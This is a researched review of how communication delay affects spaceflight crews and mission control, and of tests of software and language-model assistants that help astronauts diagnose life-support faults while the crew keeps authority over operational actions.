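Researchers on Earth can test longer delays and simulate system failures. In a laboratory experiment by Fischer and Mosier (2014), teams took significantly longer to repair simulated failures when messages were delayed, mainly when they spoke instead of typing. Karasinski and colleagues add that teams without a delay may have been more prone to incorrect repairs. If so, waiting for an answer gives people time to reconsider, as the veto period seemed to do in one of the AutoCAMS studies. That would help when a crew has hours to respond to a fault, but not when a capsule is leaking.

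Delay makes spoken conversation confusing because messages cross. Suppose that, with a five-minute delay each way, an astronaut asks about closing a pump's supply line and nine minutes later asks about a valve. A minute after that, Earth's reply to the first question arrives, "yes, close it", and it sounds like an answer about the valve. Fischer, Mosier and Orasanu (2013) found that delayed messages did overlap and arrive out of sequence. Text avoids some of the confusion because people can reread it, and Karasinski and colleagues' interviewees described crews turning to text as delays grew.

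Simple rules for conversation may also help. Mosier and Fischer (2023) tested protocols for keeping track of topics and the order of messages. Crew members trained in the protocols rated their contact with mission control about as effective on delayed days as on normal ones, while untrained crew members rated it much lower. Mission control was less satisfied and complained that crews did tasks improperly and followed procedures poorly.

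Delay may also affect the workload of crews and flight controllers differently. In a simulated deep-space mission run by Frank and colleagues (2013), workload and difficulty in coordinating rose with delay. When the crew had tools for working more independently, its workload fell as the delay grew, but the flight controllers' workload still rose. Grace argues in *Investigating the Impact of Communication Delay on Mission Control* that researchers have concentrated on crews and neglected controllers. *Mars mission communication delays and impact on mission controller performance* (Diamond, Leon and de León, 2025) is one of the few direct studies of controllers, and it used a delay of 20 minutes each way.

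A longer delay can be less stressful for ground teams. In simulated Mars fieldwork described by Stevens and others (2019), the support team was more frantic with a five-minute delay than with a longer one because it still hoped to influence what the explorers were doing. With the longer delay, it accepted that it couldn't. Crews can also benefit from delay. Some of Karasinski and colleagues' interviewees liked having fewer distractions and less micromanagement, although others described severe loneliness.

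In a newer study of attention across the whole team, the management researcher Dorothy Carter and her colleagues had crews in NASA's HERA habitat work with volunteers at Michigan State University who played mission control. *NASA-backed study reveals key to teamwork under pressure* (Tekip, 2026) reports that delay disrupted what the researchers call collective attention, in which people from different disciplines focus on the same issue at the same time. The researchers see this disruption as the main link between delay and poorer team performance. Part of their evidence comes from a computer model used to simulate a larger sample, so it depends on how well the model represents real teams. Still, the idea fits the Columbus close call, where many experts were paying close attention to different things even though there was no delay.

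### What nobody has tested

Researchers have covered the range of communication delays unevenly, according to preliminary results from NASA's systematic review (Parisi and colleagues, 2024). Of the 32 experiments reviewed, drawn from 22 papers, 28 used delays of 30 seconds to 22 minutes each way and three used delays of less than two seconds. Only one tested a delay in the range expected for Artemis. That experiment did not involve spacecraft. Air traffic controllers talked to drone pilots and found a five-second delay less acceptable than a one-second delay.

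Four papers studied problem-solving with a Mars-like delay, and all of them used five minutes rather than 22. With a five-minute delay, three exchanges take half an hour, which would leave a crew in the capsule more than an hour to deal with its carbon dioxide. That crew could reasonably wait for advice, but a crew with a 22-minute delay could not. The results at five minutes may therefore be a poor guide to how a crew copes when it has to solve the problem first and tell Earth afterwards.

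The later results, from January 2025, cover 52 experiments from 48 papers. Karasinski and colleagues found 15 that were relevant to spaceflight and designed to measure the effects of delay. Only two of these tested delays of lunar length. The team also called for more direct comparisons between delays of different lengths, and with no delay, because a mission simulation often changes several things at once. In a 105-day simulated Mars mission, for instance, crew members reported better moods when they had more freedom to plan their work, but the delay began in the same period, so the researchers could not separate the effects of the two changes.

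NASA has begun to fill the gap in research on lunar communication delays. *Communication Delays in Cislunar Space* (Upasani, Mosonyi and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned laboratory experiment in which one participant plays an astronaut and another a flight controller. The pair will work together on routine and unexpected tasks, with delays of 0, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 seconds applied to speech, video, text and files. The researchers plan to measure performance, workload and situation awareness at each delay, and to look for the point at which these start to worsen.

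## How software agents are built to advise a crew

A crew that cannot wait for an answer from Earth needs some of mission control's help on board. Software agents can provide part of it. These are programs that monitor equipment, diagnose faults, retrieve procedures or propose actions for the crew. Engineers have built them for life support since the 1990s. An early one controlled the air supply and needed people only occasionally. Two later designs talk with the crew and leave the important decisions to them.

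### A controller for the air

In a 1997 NASA test, four people lived in a closed habitat for 91 days. Wheat in a separate sealed chamber turned carbon dioxide into enough oxygen for one of them, and machines regenerated oxygen for the other three. An incinerator burned the crew's solid waste, which used oxygen and produced carbon dioxide for the wheat. Someone had to keep moving the two gases between the chambers, an airlock and several tanks.

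Software did most of this work. Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues, in *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions*, describe a controller with three layers that run at the same time:

- *Skills* are the bottom layer. Each skill issues a command, such as opening a valve, and a separate check confirms from the readings that the command worked.
- *The sequencer* is the middle layer. It breaks a task into steps that suit the current conditions and starts the skills in order.
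- *The planner* is the top layer. It takes goals from engineers and works out which tasks to do and when.

Suppose the engineers want to burn waste on Thursday. The planner schedules the preparations, including new gas settings for the airlock. When it is time to supply oxygen, the sequencer turns that task into steps, and a skill opens the valve. If the flow does not rise, the sequencer can try another method. If that fails too, the planner can revise the schedule.

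The controller carried out routine actions without approval, so the engineers were on the loop. They learned of trouble from alarms in the control room. In earlier tests, they had staffed the console for two eight-hour shifts a day, or 112 hours a week. The new software typically required six to eight hours of their time a week, plus six for each burn and three for each planting and harvest. With a burn every four days, the total was roughly 20 hours a week.

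The engineers still calibrated sensors, adjusted the control strategy and dealt with surprises. When nutrients leached away and wheat died, people had to plant more and correct the nutrient balance by hand. They could suspend the software's control of a single procedure or a whole subsystem, for instance to stop it injecting carbon dioxide while someone was in the plant chamber. The software kept monitoring while its control was suspended, so the alarms still worked and its records included the changes people had made.

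Like Bainbridge, Schreckenghost and colleagues worried that engineers who rarely intervened would lose awareness and skill. They recommended displays that summarise trends, show what each automated action was meant to do and what it did, and list past faults. Such displays can help an engineer catch up quickly, but they provide no practice. The team mainly reported hours saved and reliable operation, which do not indicate whether the engineers became slower at handling faults.

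### Agents for the engineers on call

The same kind of controller later ran a water-recovery system in a laboratory with no crew. It operated for 98.75 percent of the year from spring 2001 to spring 2002, or all but about four and a half days. One engineer was on call each week and checked the system from the office three or four times a day, including weekends. With four evenly spaced checks a day, a fault that raised no alarm would go unseen for three hours on average and six at most.

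To avoid relying on these checks, the team designed a software agent, called a proxy, for each engineer. A separate program would monitor the water system and broadcast important events. The proxy would then use its engineer's role, location and preferences to determine whether the engineer needed to know, and choose how intrusive the message should be. By 2002, the team had a prototype that handled notifications, the status of tasks and people's locations.

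Proxies would also coordinate commands. If an engineer closed a valve to change a filter, the controller might detect the falling flow and reopen the valve, or a second engineer might do so from another office. A proxy would check that the first engineer had authority to issue the command, suspend any automated task that conflicted with it and notify everyone else. This part of the design was still preliminary in 2002.

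The proxies passed on what the controller detected, but they could not diagnose a fault that the controller could not recognise. Schreckenghost and colleagues list unsolved problems, including how to build software that can detect when a situation is beyond its abilities.

### Daphne-AT: advice without control

Daphne-AT, a virtual assistant from Texas A&M University, helps astronauts detect, diagnose and resolve life-support anomalies when they cannot rely on mission control. It recommends a course of action, and the crew carries it out. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Treatment in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Dutta, Balcells-Quintana and colleagues, 2020) describes its requirements and structure.

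Daphne-AT uses live telemetry from the simulated life support in HERA, the NASA habitat on Earth. It also uses a knowledge graph, which links facts about components, the anomalies that affect them and the procedures that resolve those anomalies. Selva, Josan and colleagues (2022) write in *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* that the graph has several hundred entries and links, which the team took largely from HERA procedures.

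Suppose the airflow reading from a carbon dioxide removal unit falls. According to Texas A&M Engineering, the software agent Daphne-AT compares telemetry with normal ranges and alerts the crew when a value is outside its range. It then looks for known anomalies that match the pattern of readings, lists possible causes and how likely each is, and offers the procedures for them. An astronaut can ask questions before choosing a procedure.

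A clogged filter and a faulty sensor could both produce this low reading. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment*, use this example to explain that the first version of their assistant worked only from telemetry, so an astronaut who had looked at the filter could not enter what they had seen. The team therefore began work on a version that would prompt the astronaut to inspect the filter and then update its diagnosis.

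With some assumed numbers, the update might work like this. The telemetry gives a 60 percent chance of a clogged filter and 40 percent of a faulty sensor. A clogged filter looks clean 10 percent of the time, perhaps because the dirt is deep inside. If the sensor is at fault, the filter looks clean 80 percent of the time. The astronaut reports a clean filter, and Bayes' rule gives:

**P(sensor | clean filter) = (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.84**

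The sensor is now the leading explanation, and the crew can test it before taking the unit apart.

This result depends on the list of causes being complete. A failing fan would also reduce the airflow and leave the filter clean. If this failure had initially been half as likely as a faulty sensor, the correct probabilities would be 59 percent for the sensor and 30 percent for the fan. Software without the fan in its graph would still report 84 percent for the sensor, because it considers only the causes that people have entered.

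Selva, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*, called their methods for detecting and diagnosing anomalies "relatively unsophisticated". Bioastronautics and Human Performance's *Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Treatment during Long Duration Exploration Missions* lists starting a dialogue and explaining recommendations among the virtual assistant's more advanced skills. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that compared likelihoods expressed in words with numerical scores and detailed reasons. The fuller explanations helped most when the diagnosis was uncertain.

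Speech was harder to add than the designers expected. Speech recognition that had worked in the laboratory did much worse in HERA, probably because of echoes. The software also had trouble with words that sound alike, such as "two" and "to". Crew members needed to talk to it while their hands were busy, but it had no wake word to signal that someone was addressing it. The team dropped the natural-language interface for that series of missions.

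### Separating the conversation from the evidence

The newest of the three designs, published in 2026, uses a language model, the kind of program behind modern chatbots. Such a model can interpret a loosely worded question, but it can also write a fluent answer that is false. Lopez-Francos and colleagues therefore use it to run the conversation and coordinate the work, but keep the evidence and the controls in other programs.

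The process starts when the caution and warning system, other fault-detection software or an astronaut reports an anomaly. A program called the triage state manager then opens a record of the ranked possible causes, the evidence, and every request and decision so far. Each piece of evidence is recorded with its source, time, place and a measure of its quality. New entries do not erase old ones, so controllers on Earth can later follow how the diagnosis developed.

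The record also distinguishes between "no ammonia found", "the measurement failed" and "nobody measured". A chatbot could report all three as "no ammonia detected", although only the first is evidence against a leak.

The language model may ask the crew questions, request data or propose an inspection by a robot. It cannot edit the record directly, set the probability of a cause, approve its own requests or steer the robot. A diagnostic program ranks the causes, and an authority layer checks each request against permissions and safety rules. If the language model misstates a pressure in conversation, the figure in the record remains correct.

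The design treats actions that gather information, which Lopez-Francos and colleagues call epistemic, differently from operational actions, which change the vehicle. The language model can choose epistemic actions only from a fixed list. Operational actions run through conventional, predictable software and need the crew's authorisation, except for pre-approved safing. The crew can accept, change, decline or postpone a proposal.

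The distinction is harder to apply to real troubleshooting. In 2013, controllers moved the jammed valve in steps and stopped the pump to learn what was wrong. Those tests gathered information by changing the vehicle, so under this design they would need authorisation. That is probably the safer rule, but software then cannot investigate some faults on its own.

### The ammonia scenario

Lopez-Francos and colleagues use the false ammonia alarm of 2015 to show how their design might work on the way to Mars. In their scenario, an alarm indicates possible ammonia in a crew module, and safing shuts off the ventilation. The software prompts the crew to move to a safe area and confirm that everyone is there. It then prompts them to report any irritation, haze, droplets or strange noises they noticed before leaving.

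The software repeats each answer back to the crew for confirmation and stores both the original words and its interpretation. This could catch some of the speech-recognition errors that Daphne-AT made in HERA. Nobody has noticed anything, so a leak is less likely but still possible. The diagnostic program ranks three explanations: a real leak, a fault in the sensors or data-handling equipment, and some other cooling problem.

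To tell these apart, the software proposes using a free-flying robot that is already inside the closed module. After the authority layer approves the request, the robot photographs the heat exchanger, measures its temperature and samples the air. It finds no ammonia. Separate checks show that a data-handling unit is in an inconsistent state, so a false reading becomes the leading explanation.

The crew stays out of the module, because a clean sample from one place does not show that all the air is safe. If the chance of a real leak was 10 percent before the inspection, and the robot would miss one leak in five because the fans have stopped and the air is not mixing, the chance after a negative reading is still about 2 percent. That is well above 1 in 5,000, the lowest risk to which a crew should respond under the losses assumed in the earlier alarm example.

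With the crew's permission, conventional software restarts the data-handling unit, and the false reading clears. The language model still may not declare the module safe without an independent measurement of the cabin air and confirmation from the crew.

In 2015, the crew could not measure ammonia in the closed segment, and a robot like this could have helped. It might not have resolved the second scare, when the response to the first alarm raised cabin pressure. The diagnostic program would have needed to include that response among its possible explanations.

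The prototype ran this scenario from start to finish with made-up telemetry, a mock heat exchanger and a robot that drove to the exchanger instead of flying. The robot took real pictures, but the ammonia reading was simulated. The demonstration showed that the parts could work together. Lopez-Francos and colleagues did not measure whether the system diagnoses faults more accurately or whether a crew would perform better with it, and they leave that to future work.

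### What can go wrong with a language model

*NealAI*, by Knestel, Mayershofer and colleagues, describes a harder test of language models. In July 2025, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tried an assistant, also called NealAI, with an astronaut on the International Space Station who was controlling four robots on Earth. The test did not involve life support, but the assistant had the similar job of answering an astronaut's questions about complicated equipment whose state kept changing.

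NealAI uses a small language model that runs on a local computer. It sorts each question into one of five types and fetches the matching information, such as a description of the control screen or the steps needed before a robot can pick something up. The model then writes an answer from that information. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation and use it to make a model rely less on what it learned in training.

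In a later test with simulated robots, a member of the research team judged 76 percent of NealAI's answers to 387 questions to be correct. The figure was about 86 percent when the model had chosen the right source of information and 43 percent when it had not. For questions about the control screen, it was only 5 percent with the wrong source. When the astronaut asked how to realign the overlays on the screen, the model also sorted the question wrongly and made up an answer.

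The chance of an error also grows with each question. If each answer had an independent 76 percent chance of being right, a crew that asked ten questions during a fault would have only a 6 percent chance of getting ten correct answers. Even at 99 percent accuracy, the crew would have about a 10 percent chance of getting at least one wrong answer. NealAI's safety check tested whether an answer was about the mission, not whether it was true.

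An assistant that relies on an earlier part of the conversation may give stale information, such as describing a pump as stopped after someone has restarted it. NealAI reduces this risk by fetching the robots' current state for each question. But the extra information made the model worse at sorting most questions, as the table shows.

| Type of question | Sorted correctly with robot information | Sorted correctly without it |
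|---|---|---|
| Mission plan | 89% | 97% |
| General | 82% | 93% |
| Control screen | 74% | 92% |
| Steering a robot by hand | 71% | 90% |
| A specific robot action | 74% | 48% |

The researchers had also turned off the model's memory of the conversation, because longer inputs lowered the quality of its answers. When the astronaut asked "And how fast is that?", NealAI rejected the question as outside the mission. To deal with stale information, Lopez-Francos and colleagues instead keep the vehicle's state in the separate record and check how recent each item is.

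*Persuasive explanations.* When asked which robot was fastest, NealAI replied, "Bert, the quadruped robot designed for exploration, can move the fastest." The answer was wrong, but it sounded informed because it included a true description of Bert that had no bearing on speed. A wrong diagnosis of a life-support fault could likewise include true but irrelevant details about the equipment. People in the AutoCAMS experiments followed wrong diagnoses even after opening readings that contradicted them, so a crew may need to see the evidence next to any explanation.

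NealAI also correctly identified which robots resembled dogs, and reported that it had no information about Bert's speed or which robot had the most cameras. A larger or newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, and Knestel and colleagues plan to try a larger one. Their results are a poor guide to how often a future assistant will be wrong, but they show what kinds of errors its designers should test for.

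### NASA's case for supporting the crew

In *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration*, Wu and Vera (2019) argue for supporting the crew's judgement rather than replacing it with software that diagnoses and repairs faults on its own. Their report follows a NASA meeting of 59 people from government, universities and industry. Wu and Vera expect a future spacecraft to have only some of mission control's abilities, and they consider people far better at adapting to new problems than any existing or foreseeable technology.

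They write that existing tools could solve only problems similar to ones that had occurred before. One speaker's team examined three cases of troubleshooting and replanning from a NASA mission in an undersea habitat. In one, a laptop for sequencing DNA would not charge because its power connector needed very precise placement. The team scored the work on 21 criteria, from 1 (very difficult for machine learning) to 5 (very easy). The three cases scored between 1.8 and 3.5, and the team judged none of them suitable for machine learning.

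Three cases are a small sample, and the scores depended on the team's judgement of 2018 technology. The claim about foreseeable technology is now the weakest part of the argument, because language models can answer questions that nobody programmed them to answer. But diagnostic programs still have trouble with causes missing from their data, and someone still has to look at the filter or reseat the connector. Wu and Vera also report developers' warning that users tend to trust imperfect aids too much.

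Wu and Vera want the crew to have support when a failure affects a critical system, its consequences are unclear and work has to start at once. An assistant could save the crew much of the searching in these cases. Wu and Vera do not ask the crew to think through every failure, because emergencies have established responses and some slow faults can wait for the ground.

People also make mistakes, as they did when they misdiagnosed the leak in Luca Parmitano's spacesuit. So the case for requiring a person's approval depends on how many of the software's mistakes that person would catch and how much harm the delay would cause.

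### When approval is worth the wait

A simple calculation compares the two. Suppose a share *p* of the software's proposals are wrong, the crew catches a share *c* of those, and each one that gets through does an amount of harm *H*. Approval is worthwhile when:

**p × c × H > cost of checking + cost of waiting**

Suppose 5 percent of proposals are wrong and the crew catches 60 percent of those. The software proposes switching to a backup fan, and a needless switch would waste one hour of crew time. Asking for approval then saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 1 hour, or about two minutes, on average. A ten-minute check would take more time than it saves. But if the proposal would use up the only spare part for the oxygen generator, and a mistake would be as bad as losing 1,000 hours of crew time, asking for approval saves the equivalent of 30 hours on average.

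These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the harm done when a crew refuses a correct proposal. The calculation still gives designers a reason to set the software's authority separately for each action. The 1997 controller could safely move gases by itself because the task was narrow, engineers understood it well, and they could suspend the software's control. Those conditions would not justify letting the same program replace a part the crew could not do without.

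Approval becomes a formality when *c* falls close to zero. This can happen if the crew sees only the software's explanation, has no time to look further or has no alternative to choose. Too many approval requests can have the same effect, much as a flood of alarms leads operators to silence them to stop the noise.

Instructors could not tell from an approval record alone whether a crew is still checking the software's proposals. If a crew approves 200 proposals in a row, the software may have been right every time, or the crew may have stopped checking. Instructors could find out by including some wrong proposals in simulator sessions and counting how many the crew rejects.

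The danger of waiting depends mostly on the time to effect. The next table uses the times calculated earlier to show how much of that time a ten-minute check would take.

| Failure | Time available | Share used by a ten-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| No carbon dioxide removal, station | 45 hours | 0.4% |
| No oxygen supply, capsule | 6 hours | 3% |
| No carbon dioxide removal, capsule | 1.75 hours | 10% |
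| 1 cm² leak, capsule | 7 minutes | More than all of it |

In a leaking capsule, waiting for approval could do more harm than acting on a false alarm, so engineers have to approve the response before the flight.

A compromise is to give the crew a set time to veto the software's action. But if an astronaut needs 15 minutes to wake up and read the data, a 10-minute limit effectively leaves the decision to the software.

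Sleep also complicates the rule that Lopez-Francos and colleagues propose. It lets software carry out pre-authorised, reversible actions by itself when nobody is aboard, but requires permission for anything consequential when a crew is present, even if everyone is asleep. If designers count a switch to a backup fan as consequential, the software would have to wake someone to approve it.

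## Whether advisory software helps: tests on crews and controllers

Only tests on people can show how much a crew gains from advice and how often it would catch bad advice. Researchers have tested advisory software with students, astronauts and flight controllers, in laboratories, in habitats on Earth and on the International Space Station. Most participants liked it, but there is less evidence that it made them better at handling faults.

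### Students with Daphne-AT

Daphne-AT, the assistant that diagnoses life-support anomalies and recommends procedures, did well in its first laboratory experiment. In *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, Josan, Dutta and colleagues (2022) tested 12 people with a background in science or engineering and an average age of 25. They worked in a virtual 3D model of NASA's HERA habitat with simulated telemetry. Each person had one session with the assistant and one without, and tried to resolve five anomalies in each, such as a failed carbon dioxide removal assembly.

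| Measure | With Daphne-AT | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies resolved, out of five | 4.1 | 2.7 | 0.002 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 45.5 | 66.0 | 0.002 |
| Situation awareness, self-rated | 5.2 | 4.4 | 0.052 |

People resolved 82 percent of the anomalies with a software assistant, compared with 54 percent without it. They also worked faster with it, according to Texas A&M Engineering.

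The difference in situation awareness was not significant, though people rated their understanding higher and the demands on their attention lower with the assistant. Self-ratings are a doubtful measure of awareness because someone who confidently follows a wrong diagnosis will probably report understanding the situation well.

The conditions also favoured the assistant. In TWiT's *More AI in Space* (2025), a podcast interview, project leader Daniel Selva said that people working without it had a manual of about ten pages on the equipment, its typical anomalies and how to resolve them. He also said that Daphne-AT almost always gave the right answer. The anomalies were built around HERA's equipment, and the assistant's knowledge graph came largely from HERA's procedures. The experiment therefore mainly shows that beginners in a hurry do better with a reliable lookup tool than with a manual.

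### Crews in HERA

The team then tested Daphne-AT on people who knew the equipment better. Eight four-person crews of engineers, pilots, nurses and other professionals each lived in HERA for 45 days. Texas A&M Engineering reports that the assistant did not significantly change how long they took to resolve anomalies.

Selva and colleagues describe the experiment in the first of these missions, which ran from October to December 2021. Each crew member worked alone on six scenarios, three with the assistant and three without. The crew then handled six harder scenarios together, again using the assistant for half of them. After that mission, the team wrote that all its results so far, in the laboratory and in HERA, showed significant improvements. The HERA part of that claim was based on four people, and the later result on timing does not support it.

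The two settings differed in several ways at once:

| | Laboratory | HERA |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 graduate students | 32 professionals |
| Time to learn the tool and equipment | About two hours | Up to 45 days |
| Help without the assistant | Ten-page manual | One-page emergency chart |
| Time to resolve anomalies | Shorter with the assistant | No significant difference |

Selva suspects that the emergency chart explains much of the gap. HERA's chart, which he said came from actual space operations, lists each known anomaly beside the readings that identify it and the procedure that fixes it. An astronaut who sees high carbon dioxide, low oxygen and high humidity can look up that combination and start the procedure. For a simple or familiar fault, this may be quicker than consulting an assistant.

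If he is right, the two results don't conflict, because Daphne-AT beat a manual in one test and roughly tied with a good chart in the other. Training could also explain the difference, since people who had practised with the equipment for weeks may have recognised the faults without Daphne-AT or the chart. A small experiment could separate these explanations by giving students the chart, or by giving trained crews only the manual.

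A small sample is a less convincing explanation. If the laboratory study used an ordinary paired t-test, its p-value of 0.002 from 12 people implies a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations. A similar comparison of 32 people would almost certainly detect an effect of that size, and would have an 80 percent chance of detecting one of about half a standard deviation. This estimate is rough because one study measured the number of anomalies resolved and the other measured the time taken, and because three scenarios per condition measure each person's performance imprecisely. A modest benefit could still have gone undetected.

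Selva expects an assistant to help most with complex or unknown anomalies, where nobody can match the readings to a line on a chart. But Daphne-AT also works from a list of known anomalies, so a new fault would be missing from both the chart and the list. The assistant is more likely to help when several known faults overlap. The team wrote some scenarios in which one failure caused another or two happened together.

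Both studies are limited because everyone in them knew that nobody was in danger. Selva thinks this changes how people behave, and no experiment can ethically remove the limitation.

### Trust and explanations

The trust scores do not support the idea that the HERA crews ignored the assistant because they distrusted it. *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) reports scores on a standard questionnaire for the 12 laboratory participants and for 16 people from four HERA missions. The laboratory participants, who worked alone, averaged 30.7. The HERA participants averaged 26.0 after working alone and 30.6 after working as crews. The 4.7-point difference between the two groups when working alone has a standard error of about 4.1, so it could easily be chance.

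Individuals differed more than the groups did. Selva recalled that a couple of airline pilots were more reluctant to use the assistant. One of them was the mission's commander and felt responsible for keeping control. Trust generally grew with use, which was reasonable for software that was nearly always right. These studies could not show whether the same people would have stopped trusting it in time if it had been wrong. When the team varied the assistant's accuracy in later experiments, trust rose and fell with it.

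The newer experiment by Dutta and colleagues, which compared brief and detailed explanations, also tested what happens when the assistant's diagnosis is uncertain. Each session included some cases where the evidence clearly indicated one cause and others where it did not.

Performance fell significantly in the uncertain cases. Detailed explanations helped most there, so a crew should be able to read the software's reasoning when the leading diagnosis is weak and skip it when the answer is clear. The drop also qualifies Selva's expectation about complex anomalies, because the software has the least information in the cases where a crew most needs advice.

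### Experienced crews with a delayed mission control

Daphne-AT's users had no mission control to turn to, whereas a crew on the way to Mars would have one, though messages would be delayed by many minutes. *Autonomous Mission Operations*, by Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues, gives a full account of the simulated deep-space mission mentioned earlier. This 2012 NASA test included both crew and ground controllers, who were far more experienced than the participants in the laboratory studies.

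Four crews took part in the tests, which were held in a habitat at Johnson Space Center. Each crew had an astronaut who had flown in space as its commander, and three experienced trainers and flight controllers as its other members. Eight flight controllers supported the crews from a nearby control room. In each two-hour run, the crew worked through a timetable of ordinary jobs, such as transferring water and cleaning an exercise machine, with a communication delay of 50 seconds or five minutes each way.

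Some runs included two equipment failures. After 30 minutes, a valve in the water system stuck fully open. After 75 minutes, a power converter shut off while its switch still showed "on", so the crew could not find the fault just by looking at the switch. Other runs included a medical emergency, and some had no surprises.

The crews first worked with tools like those on the station: voice calls, static documents and alarms that only checked readings against limits. They then repeated the same combinations of delay and scenario with new tools, including text messages and electronic procedures that showed controllers which step the crew had reached. A program called Advanced Caution and Warning (ACAWS) diagnosed electrical faults and recommended a procedure. It combined the results of pass-or-fail tests with a model of how the parts were connected. When the tests could not single out one failed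 part, it listed the parts that might have failed.

Participants rated their workload from 1 to 10, with any rating above 3 meaning that it should be reduced. The crews' average rose from 3.25 at the short delay to 4.1 at the long one with the old tools, but did not rise with the new ones. Coordination between crew and ground also became significantly easier with the new tools, and people spent less time talking.

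The paper's statistical results are weaker than its summary's claim that the tools lowered workload for both groups. Crews' workload did not differ significantly overall between the old and new tools, but the new tools did remove the extra workload that came with a longer delay, and that effect was significant. For controllers, the reduction fell just short of significance, and that analysis covered only the four busiest of the eight positions because the others had so little to do.

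Some controllers found that the new tools gave them more to watch. They now had two text windows as well as the voice channels, and they could follow every step the crew took. A crew can ignore much of what the ground is doing, but controllers feel responsible for keeping up with the crew, so extra information tends to add to their work.

The tools made no clear difference to how many jobs the crews finished. With either set of tools, crews finished about one fewer job per run under the longer delay. Frank and colleagues suggest that people had spare attention and tried harder when conditions were worse. Participants rated the test's realism at 3.1 out of 5, mainly because the habitat's systems were much simpler than a spacecraft's. On a more complicated vehicle, a delay might have affected the work itself as well as how hard it felt.

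Two features of the study design make the benefit hard to measure. Every crew used the old tools first, so by the time they got the new ones they had practised the timetable and, in some cases, already dealt with the failed converter. The crews also got all the new tools at once, so the effect of ACAWS can't be separated from that of the others. Texting may account for much of the improvement. Participants said it was a great relief to be able to reread a message instead of writing down what they had heard.

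Frank and colleagues also don't report any run in which ACAWS gave a wrong diagnosis. One controller said the program guided the crew well, "so there was little need for us to do anything other than concur". That is a benefit if the controller still checked each recommendation, but in the AutoCAMS experiments, people agreed just as readily with some wrong diagnoses.

Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports a later, much larger test of ACAWS, in which NASA ran it on data from Orion's first uncrewed test flight, with about 2,500 measurements and 3,500 possible failures. Flight controllers who evaluated it thought that, with enough training, it would help them understand failures and respond faster. Their opinion is useful evidence, but it does not measure how they would perform with the software.

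### Astronauts manage a water analyser

Similar software has also supported astronauts in orbit. For seven months, station crews took over work that ground teams normally do for the Total Organic Carbon Analyzer, which checks water quality, and the station's support laptops. NASA chose noncritical equipment that resembled what a distant crew might have to manage alone.

For the analyser, the software monitored 22 measurements and checked for 70 faults. It also helped the crew plan up to six activities at a time within ten constraints. The astronauts could see diagrams and data not normally available to them on the station. They managed the equipment on 22 occasions, and Frank reports a success rate of 88 percent for the analyser.

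This is the most realistic of these trials, because the crew, the equipment and the competing demands on their time were all real. It is also one of the hardest to interpret, because the 88 percent is for the crew and software together and does not show whether the astronauts corrected the software or the software corrected them. There is no matching figure for the ground team. Frank does not state how many activities the percentage is based on. If there were 25, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 70 to 96 percent.

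Whether an 88 percent success rate is acceptable depends on the machine. A crew that mishandles one water test in eight can probably repeat the test. The same error rate would be alarming for the oxygen generator, where a mistaken restart could cause a fire.

### Software, Earth, or both

The "Staying Alive!" experiment tested whether advice from software can replace delayed advice from Earth, or whether a crew needs both. It was part of AMADEE-24, a simulated Mars mission that the Austrian Space Forum ran in 2024.

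*Staying Alive* (Bhatia, Schirm and colleagues, 2024) describes how the crew maintained and repaired a simulated photobioreactor, a tank that uses light to grow organisms and can form part of a life-support system. They had on-screen instructions and written manuals for each task. They worked under four conditions: with no further support, with an AI chatbot, with a support centre on a ten-minute delay, or with both. After each run, they answered questions about their performance and the help they had received.

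These four conditions are an improvement on a test that introduces everything at once. If, hypothetically, crews completed 50 percent of repairs alone, 70 percent with the chatbot, 70 percent with help from Earth and 72 percent with both, the chatbot would be a good substitute for Earth's help but would add almost nothing to it. If crews with both completed 90 percent, the chatbot and Earth would be providing different kinds of help.

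The experiment is well designed, but its workshop abstract gives no scores and so provides no evidence yet that the chatbot helped. A single analog crew also provides few runs for each condition, and its members learn the machine as they go. A larger version would need several crews that work through the four conditions in different orders.

### Operators who find out afterwards

Ground operators of uncrewed spacecraft face a different problem. A radio signal from Neptune takes about four hours to reach Earth, so the spacecraft's software has to act first and operators have to reconstruct what it did. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (2021) describes tools that Castano, Vaquero and colleagues designed at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory to help with this, and tried as mock-ups on the lab's operators and scientists.

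In one scenario, a camera resets while the spacecraft is mapping Neptune's moon Triton. The software detects the reset, checks that the camera works and replans the remaining pictures. The map that reaches Earth may look nearly complete, but operators still have to discover that the camera reset and decide whether it is likely to happen again.

One set of tools lets operators state their goals before the event and simulate how the software might pursue them. Another set reconstructs the spacecraft's condition afterwards and relates each decision to the goals, the state of the equipment and what the software had detected. The tools were mock-ups, and the mission was hypothetical. Castano and colleagues concluded that the tools suited the job, but they called the results preliminary.

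The study is several years old and covered science operations, but the danger it addresses also exists in life support, where software can hide a machine's decline by compensating for it. A controller might see steady carbon dioxide readings for weeks while the software runs the removal equipment harder and harder. The display should therefore show both the reading and what the software is doing to keep it normal.

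### Tests of newer language models

Most of the results above predate modern chatbots. HERA's 2021–22 missions did not test Daphne-AT as a conversational assistant, because the team had dropped its natural-language interface. Selva said in 2025 that Daphne now uses a language model to answer questions, drawing on the same restricted store of facts.

Developers have mostly tested the accuracy of the newer systems themselves. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* (2026) describes SpaceHMchat, a chat assistant for spacecraft power systems. In 50 randomly chosen tasks, it correctly identified the power system's operating condition every time, and all 350 of its reasoning steps were correct. It took no more than three seconds.

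That is a strong score, but 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with an error rate of up to about 6 percent. The figures also describe only the assistant. An operator may misunderstand a correct answer, ignore it, or rely on the assistant so heavily that they miss its first mistake. The ammonia demonstration by Lopez-Francos and colleagues did not measure a crew's performance either, so neither result establishes whether a language model would help astronauts with a life-support fault.

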